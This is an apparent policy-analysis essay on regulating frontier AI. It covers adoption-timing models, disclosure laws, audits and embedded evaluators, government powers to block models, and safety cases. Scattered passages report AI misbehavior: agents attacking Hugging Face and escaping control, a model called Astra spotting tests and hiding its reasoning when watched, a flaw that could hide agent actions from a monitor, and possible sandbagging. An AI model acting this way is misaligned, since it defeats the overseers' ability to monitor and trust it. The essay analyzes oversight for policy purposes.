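The first two models assume that companies will use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask when they should start. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that is more productive and improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful. If it does, a sector using it suffers damage that grows with the technology's power, and may be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools' dependence on language models, for example, might be hard to reverse.

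A sector should switch when the extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

*N* − *O* > *p* × [*O*/(*r* − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *g*ₙ)]

*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates, and *r* is the rate at which society discounts the future. The damage after a disaster is *d* times the new technology's output, where *d* is at least 1. The first term in the brackets is the value of the old technology that the sector can no longer use, and the second is the net harm from the new one. The chance *p* of getting stuck in a given year is the product of the probability that a disaster is coming at all, the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and the probability that the sector can't switch back.

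In an invented example, the old technology produces 1, with output growing at 2% a year, and the new one produces 1.5, growing at 3%. The discount rate is 5% and the damage is twice output. People think there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it would take ten years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors would be stuck. Then *p* is 1% and the loss in the brackets is about 108. The sector should wait, because switching now brings a gain of 0.5 but an expected loss of 1.08.

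Waiting helps because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. With these figures, the sector should switch after about seven years if nothing has gone wrong. It should switch at once if only one sector in ten would get stuck, or if the damage would merely cancel the new technology's output. The least dangerous sectors therefore go first, and the others follow as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society cares only about average outcomes, so their case for delay rests on irreversibility and doesn't require an aversion to risk.

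Faster progress can make the right delay longer. If the new technology grows at 4% instead of 3%, the wait in the example rises from about seven years to nearly eleven. The future damage from a stuck sector grows along with the technology, while a few years' delay gives up little compared with the enormous gains still to come.

This surprising result depends on the damage growing with capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman rerun the model with a fixed amount of damage in their *Online Appendix* (2024), faster growth calls for faster adoption. They argue that AI harms mostly grow with capability. That seems right for cyberattacks and weapons, but some harms have an upper limit. The case for gradual adoption is more robust, since it still holds when sectors differ in how much they gain and how likely they are to get stuck.

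A more doubtful assumption in the model is that society learns about the danger simply by waiting, no matter how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can often recognize misuse before a technology is widespread. But if a problem shows up only in use, nobody can learn about it under a complete ban, and the better policy is to allow limited use and monitor it closely.

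### Limits by sector or one general tax

In this model, unregulated companies adopt the new technology too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. A tax on using it would slow them down. But a single tax rate adds the same cost in every sector, so it can delay adoption without changing which sectors adopt first.

A uniform tax on AI adoption is a problem when the most dangerous uses are not the ones companies fear most. Suppose AI-written disinformation would do 3 units of damage to the public but only 0.5 to social media platforms, while failures in freight planning would do 1.5 units of damage to the public and 1 to freight companies. The public would want freight to adopt first. If the two sectors are otherwise alike, the platforms adopt first under any uniform tax, since they have less to lose. A tax high enough to hold back the platforms would hold back freight for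 even longer.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that a separate tax for each sector can produce the ideal timing. A single tax can do so only if the sectors rank in the same order by companies' private losses as by the public's losses. When the two orders differ, limits set by sector have an advantage, provided the regulator knows roughly where the damage would fall.

A cruder option is to ban the technology in the riskiest sectors until the danger looks small enough. The appendix contains a proof that a well-chosen temporary ban can do better than no regulation. The proof doesn't show that such a ban always beats the best general tax, and a ban that covers the wrong sectors or lasts too long could easily do worse.

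Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find a different weakness in taxes. The regulator can't set the right rate because developers disagree about how risky their systems are and it can't observe what they believe. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator decide case by case whether a system can be released immediately or needs a limited trial first, then use the trial's results to release or withdraw it.

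### What the models leave out

The regulators in these models know far more about safety than real ones do. Laufer and colleagues' regulator can observe a product's exact safety, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. Real evaluators rely on test scores, which may overstate an AI model's safety, so a rule that looks strict can still backfire. Suppose scores run 0.15 too high and the companies know it. A minimum of 0.60 on the specialist is then effectively 0.45, which, with an even revenue split, is in the range where safety falls.

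These analyses also mostly leave out competition between developers. Laufer and colleagues model only one developer. Tsoy argues in an appendix that adding providers would lower fees without changing safety investment, but that conclusion depends on customers finding it hard to switch providers, and the analysis leaves out any race to build the next AI model.

The largest gap for frontier AI is internal deployment. The first two models do not cover an AI system that a developer uses only for its own research, because no specialist improves it and no customer bargains over the fee. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a developer's own research could count as another sector. The developer would keep most of the gains and bear only part of the damage from any disaster, so it would probably adopt early and be poorly suited to a uniform tax.

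Even a sector limit may come too late if the research itself is irreversible. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) assumes that it is: "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to." On that assumption, a school could in principle stop using a chatbot, but developers would still know how to build a dangerous model. A regulator would therefore have to control which models developers build as well as where other companies use them.

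## What do disclosure, audits and outside evaluators change?

Disclosure laws let developers decide which models to build but require them to reveal more about those decisions. These laws work by giving customers, investors, courts and employees more information to act on.

Suppose customers would pay $100 for a model from a careful developer and $80 for one from a careless developer. If they can't tell the two apart and half of developers are careful, they pay $90 for either, and the careful developer gets nothing for its extra work. If it can prove that it is careful, it gets $100. Customers then become suspicious of developers that offer no proof, and the price of those models falls to $80, so a careful developer gets $20 more than a careless one. But somebody has to check, because if any developer can just say it is careful, the price stays at $90.

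Better information does less to prevent catastrophes. A customer who learns that a model slightly raises the risk of a pandemic has little reason to pay more for a safer one, because the pandemic could reach them whichever model they buy. Courts, legislators and employees probably matter more here than customers.

### What developers must disclose, and to whom

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the law's four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act requires the same framework and release report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A large developer's release report must summarize its risk assessments and their results and state how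 far outside evaluators took part, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must tell this office who owns them before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and must share the cost of administering these filings, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The office can also write rules to implement the Act, filling in details the legislature left vague.

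The EU relies more on reports to officials. Companies can sign its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models carry systemic risk give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

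| | Public | Government | Deadline for incident reports | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework; report at release | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Developer states how far outsiders took part |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework; report at release | Ownership statement; incidents | 72 hours, or 24 if harm is imminent | Developer states how far outsiders took part |
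| Illinois SB 315 | Framework; report at release | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents | 72 hours, or 24 if harm is imminent | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where necessary | Full framework and model reports; incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent evaluation, with exceptions |

Information that goes only to the government can't influence customers or investors. Under SB 53, developers in California submit summaries of risk from internal use confidentially, and the law exempts these from public records requests, according to CalMatters. Secrecy probably makes developers more candid, and it keeps dangerous details away from criminals. But only officials can react to what may be the most important information, and the law gives them no power to stop the work.

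The definition of an incident also leaves a gap. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds under SB 53: unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. California and New York also count some cases of a model deceiving its developer. New York's clause, which IRMI reproduces, covers deception only outside tests designed to elicit it, and only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents apparently injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July, so unless the deception clause applied, OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack.

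### Published promises and alleged breaches

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing developers' safety practices before and after these laws. Such a study would be difficult because the leading developers were already publishing safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had listed policies from at least eight companies by February 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. California's governor signed SB 53 more than seven months later.

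The main change under SB 53 is that a large developer now faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow its own framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. A company that writes its own framework can word it loosely enough to allow this kind of defense.

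Some developers have disclosed more than the law requires. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was at first skeptical of risk reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he concluded that Anthropic's August 2026 report contained alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose.

Outside reviews have also found weaknesses in these reports. In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This criticism doesn't show that the models are dangerous, but few readers could have judged the argument without help. During METR's (2026) earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the company sent METR a revised version, and METR expected the public report to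 be updated to match. This suggests that outside review can improve what a developer publishes.

Disclosure can also give the state evidence for a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, based partly on the company's own disclosures, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety. It also says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out for a problem every major developer has found.

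OpenAI's objection may be self-serving, but the incentive problem it describes is real. A company that looks hard for failures and reports them creates evidence against itself, while a rival that barely monitors its agents has nothing to report and may look safer. A duty to report therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor and an outside check on whether the monitoring works.

### One framework for the law and another for practice

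Anthropic wrote a safety document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi sees this as proof that the company will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". He also worries that any developer could game a required risk report, since nobody has worked out how to specify one that would be hard to game.

When Anthropic published the compliance framework in December 2025, it said the framework would cover SB 53 and other regulations. The scaling policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company considers best practice, even where that exceeds or differs from the law.

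That explanation is reasonable, and a voluntary policy can be stricter than the legal framework. But California's penalty for breaking a framework doesn't cover promises that appear only in a voluntary policy. Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which it dropped in February, was in its voluntary policy. If the pledge had been in the legal framework, Anthropic could still have dropped it, but SB 53 would have required the company to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to statements in either document.

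SB 53 encourages this split. A developer that takes nine of the ten precautions it promised has broken the law, while one that promises only five and takes them all has not, so company lawyers will prefer to promise fewer. Legislators could remove much of this incentive by setting the minimum precautions themselves, but they would need to know which precautions work.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

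Illinois's yearly audits will let an outside auditor compare a company's conduct with its published promises. This makes strong promises more credible. If a framework commits the company to stop training at a certain level of risk, for example, the auditor can check whether it stopped. Audits do little about weak promises, such as a commitment that managers will consider the risk, because the auditor can check only that they considered it.

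California's SB 813 leaves hiring a verifier optional. The state's list of approved verifiers could still help an insurer or a large customer that wants an assessment from someone the state has vetted. But if developers can choose freely from the list, they may prefer the most lenient verifier.

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a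 plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The exact numbers won't carry over to frontier models, which are much harder to measure than smoke, but that difficulty also gives a biased auditor more room to misreport.

METR avoids some of this conflict by relying on donations, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. It takes no payment from developers, although they provide access to and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A developer can still respond to an unwelcome finding by not inviting METR back, but METR's critical reviews suggest that this hasn't silenced it. An evaluator that has fewer donors, or that hopes to sell a developer other services, might find it harder to be critical.

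Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The company compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. American bank regulators get much of their money from fees on banks, so an industry can fund its overseers without controlling them. New York's levy on developers works in a similar way, and a state could use such a levy to pay auditors it assigns.

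### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Audits usually review a developer's work after the fact, while an embedded evaluator can watch it as it happens. After Anthropic committed to such access in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company's evaluators would have "employee-like access" too. The negotiations were difficult, and both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

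On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic doesn't share its model architecture with them, partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version over the summer with METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Their researchers found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* in The Straits Times. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce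 and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces Apollo's terms, which are the most detailed.

| | METR at Anthropic, from October | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Two people for three weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff |
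| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Only on OpenAI's premises and devices | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No approval needed; narrow redactions | Broad public summary; full 61-page report for OpenAI only | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Can evaluators reveal that OpenAI or Anthropic redacted something? | Yes, and they can dispute it | No | Yes, and they can explain how it affects their conclusions |

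Anthropic gives METR better terms than it gives its other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's access and publication rights after this review.

OpenAI's November agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved can contact Apollo's team, but Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people,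 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

These restrictions matter because employees often know which questions an outsider should ask. If a company chooses whom an evaluator meets, a worried engineer may never get to mention a test that went badly. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

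Evaluators also need enough time to read a company's records, or full access to them is of limited use. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) The researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

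### What the evaluators could publish

In February and March 2026, METR ran a trial assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR studied the most capable models the companies were using internally, which a review tied to public release could miss. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than the usual assessment of one model at release.

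A later METR project at Anthropic, separate from the embedded team, ran from August to October. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with research. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgment more than it should.

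Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. His argument has some support from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams take less care once they know each other's capabilities. But Anthropic also benefits from secrecy. Government evaluators could examine the missing evidence without passing it to rivals, and their confirmation would mean more to the public than the company's assurance.

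### When a developer reports a danger and carries on

Under SB 53, a developer can publish an alarming risk report and release the model on the same day, as long as the report is honest and the developer has followed its own framework. The law doesn't set a level of risk at which the developer must stop.

After METR's November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own scaling policy (quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This was her personal reading, and Anthropic had promised its own analysis of where it stood. Even if she is right, the threshold is part of a voluntary policy that Anthropic can interpret and revise.

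Disclosure makes a company slow down only if lost customers, worried investors, departing staff or lawsuits would hurt it more than the delay. In a close race, the delay would probably hurt more, and a company may prefer publishing an honest warning to slowing down. Disclosure would still give a government evidence it could use to intervene, if it had the power.

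## What happens when a government can block a model?

A government's power to intervene can take several forms. Under company licensing, a developer needs permission to train any frontier model. Under model approval, it needs permission for each model. Under a stop power, the developer doesn't need permission, but the government can order it to withdraw a model or halt work on one. The choice among these powers matters most when nobody can tell whether a model is safe.

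Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognized about half of its safety tests as tests, so its good behavior in them proved little. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it.

Under a company license, OpenAI would have had to show in advance that it was fit to train such models, for example by proving its security was good. It could then have released Astra without asking anyone. A regulator with doubts about Astra would have had to suspend the license for the whole company, a step so drastic that it might well have hesitated. If the regulator had done nothing, OpenAI would have carried on, while a new company would still have been waiting for its license.

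Under model approval, OpenAI would have had to convince the regulator that Astra was safe. The testers couldn't tell whether it was, so Astra should have stayed off the market. It would also have stayed off the market if the regulator had never made a decision. Congress could reverse that default by treating a model as approved unless the regulator objects within, say, 60 days, but then an overworked regulator would let through every model it didn't have time to review.

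Under a stop power, OpenAI could have released Astra on the day it did, and the model would have stayed on sale unless the government acted. To stop it, the government would have needed evidence that the model was dangerous, and the testers' uncertainty might not have been enough.

Whether developers should have to prove a model safe, or regulators prove it dangerous, depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose releasing a model is worth $10 billion if it is safe and causes $1 trillion in damage if it isn't. Blocking it is then better on average whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%. If the chance is 10%, a regulator that had to prove the model was probably dangerous couldn't block it, even though release has an expected loss of $100 billion and an expected gain of $9 billion. If the damage were at most $20 billion, release would be better on average until the chance of danger reached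 about 33%. The argument for making developers prove safety is therefore strongest for models that might cause a catastrophe.

The power to block a model also works badly once the developer has published the weights, because the developer can obey an order to withdraw the model but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

### Amodei's two proposals

In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the United States regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*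 that the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering.

Amodei's proposal is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the FAA that a new design is safe before airlines can fly it. Under the proposal, a developer has to have its model tested, but the government can block the model only if it finds the risk unacceptable. This is closer to compulsory testing with a power to block than to a requirement that the government approve each model. Amodei doesn't say whether a developer could release a model while officials were still deciding.

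It also left a large gap, because a company could go on using a blocked model to build the next one. In November Amodei proposed closing this gap by letting the government block training and internal deployment as well. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which he called for a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress.

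The FRONTIER Act would already reach all of these stages, but only in an emergency.

| | Amodei, June | Amodei, November | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government can block | Release | Release, training and internal deployment | Release, development and internal use |
| Ground for blocking | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Unacceptable risk to the public | Imminent catastrophic risk |
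| Outside assessment | Every model above a compute threshold | Mandatory testing by agencies or licensed organizations | At least every six months, for the largest developers |
| Protection against abuse | Only four risks count; safeguards against favoritism | Defined administrative process | Written findings, a hearing and court review |

### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

To develop or operate a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must file a yearly statement naming its owners and pay a fee. The bill gives officials no power to reject a developer as unfit, so this is a register rather than a company license. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company spending billions on AI.

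The main power is in section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order after making a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must first give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.

Suppose the developer receives the order on 1 March. It has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. To keep the model stopped, the Secretary has to issue a final order before then, with a written finding and the facts behind it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

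A Secretary who missed the April deadline would lose the power to stop that model on the existing evidence. A final order can only follow a provisional order that is still in effect, and the U.S. House text bars a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. At every stage, the developer can eventually resume if the government does nothing.

At the hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define that phrase. A federal court in Washington can then overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. A company that disobeys can be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison. Unless otherwise stated, an order also covers later models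 trained largely on the stopped model's outputs, so the developer can't evade it by copying the model's abilities into a new one.

The bill is less clear about what the Secretary would have to find. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. The Secretary could then perhaps have stopped Astra by arguing that a very capable hacking model whose tests prove little is a material risk. But a court might take "imminent" to mean that disaster is close, and OpenAI would surely argue that inconclusive tests are not evidence of danger.

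The bill is weaker when a developer's safeguards are inadequate but no catastrophe looks imminent. The largest developers must hire a licensed verifier, which recommends corrections. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough. If the verifier finds the plan inadequate, the developer must report this to the Commerce Department, but the bill itself sets no penalty for going ahead without further corrections. The department could write regulations that require corrective action. Without them, a developer could fail every assessment and still keep its model on sale, provided it filed the required documents on time.

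### Safety cases

Many proposals for deciding whether a risk is acceptable rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that its model isn't capable enough to cause a disaster, or that safeguards would contain it even if it behaved badly. Reviewers then look for flaws in the argument. In September OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before large training runs could continue.

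Safety cases are attractive because they reward whatever reduces risk. A limit on computing power slows careful and careless companies equally, but a good safety-case rule lets a careful company move sooner, which gives it a reason to pay for better monitoring or to use a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, adds that companies would slow down most when their models became most dangerous, whereas much of the extra time from a constant limit on computing power would come earlier, when it is less valuable.

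That post's best guess at the ideal system was a maximum level of risk, enforced by outside assessors. But a model that counts as "safe enough" under such a limit could be far from safe in the ordinary sense. In the post's example, each company could run about a 1% chance per month of irreversible AI takeover. If three companies each ran that risk, the combined chance would reach 40% in about 17 months. For comparison, the FAA's limit on catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. The post's limit is so high because, in the same example, racing ahead at full speed carried a 75% risk.

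By 30 November the same group had published a post against using safety cases to control the pace of AI. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that the approach would fail if governments tried it today, though he does not dispute that a perfect version would be good.

One of his reasons is that it acts too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. A company with poor security can also do harm before it deploys anything, since thieves could steal its research methods and use them elsewhere. This is a good objection to rules that apply only at deployment, but it is weaker against OpenAI's version, which applies during training, and against Amodei's November proposal. Even under a rule on training, though, a company can still make discoveries in small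 experiments, and those can also be stolen.

Westover's other, more serious reason is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgment, under heavy pressure to let the work continue. He expects companies to go on much as before, but with official approval.

### Research or paperwork?

A pass on a weak safety test gives a regulator little reassurance. Suppose the regulator thinks that 20 of every 100 models like this one are dangerous. All 80 safe models pass the test, but so do 10 of the dangerous ones, because they recognize it as a test. A pass therefore lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 11%. To lower it to 1%, the test would have to catch about 24 of every 25 dangerous models. Repeating the test doesn't help if the same models recognize it every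 time.

Suppose approval is worth $1 billion to a developer, which can spend $200 million on safety research or $20 million on lawyers and consultants who make its case look better. If the tests are good, the research might raise its chance of approval from 20% to 90%, worth $700 million, while the lawyers and consultants would add only five points, worth $50 million. If the tests are poor, a dangerous model might already have a 60% chance of approval. The research might then raise that chance to 70%, worth $100 million, or half of what the research costs. The lawyers and consultants might raise it to 85%, worth $250 million, so the developer would hire them and skip the research.

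These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that approval rewards safety research only to the extent that reviewers' decisions depend on how safe a model actually is. More paperwork doesn't strengthen that incentive, and neither does a higher standard if reviewers can't tell which developers meet it.

One reply is that if reviewers did reject every unconvincing case, polishing a case would not help, and developers would have a billion-dollar incentive to invent tests that models can't recognize as tests. That would be an excellent result, and a voluntary system is unlikely to produce it. But the reviewers would have to keep rejecting cases, perhaps for years, from some of the most valuable companies in the world. Westover predicts that they would give in, which seems more likely than not.

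Safety cases look more promising for narrower claims, such as that a model can't help build a biological weapon, because testers can measure a model's capabilities better than its intentions. A model might deliberately do badly on the test, but the AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably detect this, for example by training the model further on the tasks and seeing whether its scores jump. A regulator could accept safety cases about capabilities now but refuse to treat arguments that a powerful model is trustworthy as proof. Westover's group prefers to control the overall pace by limiting research computing, which inspectors can at least count.

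### Arbitrary decisions

An official who can block a model can also use that power to punish a company the president dislikes. The AI Futures Project considers safety-case rules, which require a company to argue that its model is safe, especially easy to abuse this way. A government can always find fault with one company's argument, whereas a limit on computing power would apply to every company.

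The FRONTIER Act has more safeguards than most laws that let a government block a model. It requires written reasons, sends each order to Congress within three days, and makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Its weakest point is the provisional order, which no court can review until the Secretary issues a final order, except on constitutional claims. A hostile Secretary could therefore shut down a company's best model for up to 45 days on weak evidence. That is slightly longer than the six-week training delay that Amodei called "very substantial."

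A Secretary could also show favoritism by taking no action against a friendly company's dangerous model. The bill lets a developer challenge an order but gives outsiders no procedure for demanding one.

Lifland doubts that any process can remove contested judgment calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he thinks trusting companies to weigh their own risks against the public's would be worse. His argument seems right for short emergency orders with court review, but it is less convincing for an open-ended power to refuse approval, since a company could lose years without any official having to prove anything.

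### Capture and new entrants

The economist George Stigler argued in the 1970s that regulation, "as a rule," is acquired by the industry it covers and serves that industry's interests. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies this to Amodei's calls for regulation. President Trump had asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. Stigler would answer that they seek rules that protect them from competitors.

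Amodei's proposals would restrict his own company's releases, so they are not simply self-serving. But Anthropic already tests its models heavily, so a testing mandate would cost it less than most rivals. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release and that outside testing is now normal too. He asks whether a bad result would have consequences. If it would not, a mandate would change little at Anthropic while adding costs for a newcomer.

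If approval cost $30 million per model, it would take up 0.3% of a $10 billion research budget but 30% of a $100 million one. Delay could hurt a newcomer even more, since it may have nothing else to sell while it waits, unlike an established company with an older model.

A size threshold removes most of the barrier to entry. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power costs a company nothing unless the Secretary uses it, and developers that have spent less than $1 billion on AI are exempt from the Act's expensive duties. No company that small is likely to be at the frontier soon. The barrier to entry is therefore a weak argument against requiring approval for a handful of the largest models, though it is a good argument against requiring it for every AI model.

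It is harder to prevent companies from capturing the reviewers. The 737 Max is an awkward precedent for an FAA-style system. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations under pressure to catch up with its rival Airbus. The FAA wrongly certified the aircraft. Regulators were able to ground it worldwide, but did so only after two crashes had killed 346 people. If a model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, regulators might not get a second chance.

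Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier loses its license if a model it passed turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't make. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. But the developer still chooses its verifier. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except where willful misconduct causes death or serious injury, so victims would have little legal recourse against a verifier that was merely careless.

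### Who would do the testing?

Government agencies will struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models, as Lorica (2026) argues in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested frontier models by agreement with developers, but their governments did not set them up to block releases. An agency that can block a model needs lawyers and investigators as well as testers, and it has to defend its conclusions against a company that knows far more about the model.

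Private firms could do the testing. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Lorica warns that credit-rating agencies gave top grades to risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis while banks were paying them for the ratings. He prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, an American organization that has long tested how products fail and sets its own independent standards. However, Underwriters Laboratories took decades to build its reputation, and AI models, unlike electrical appliances, can behave differently when they detect a test.

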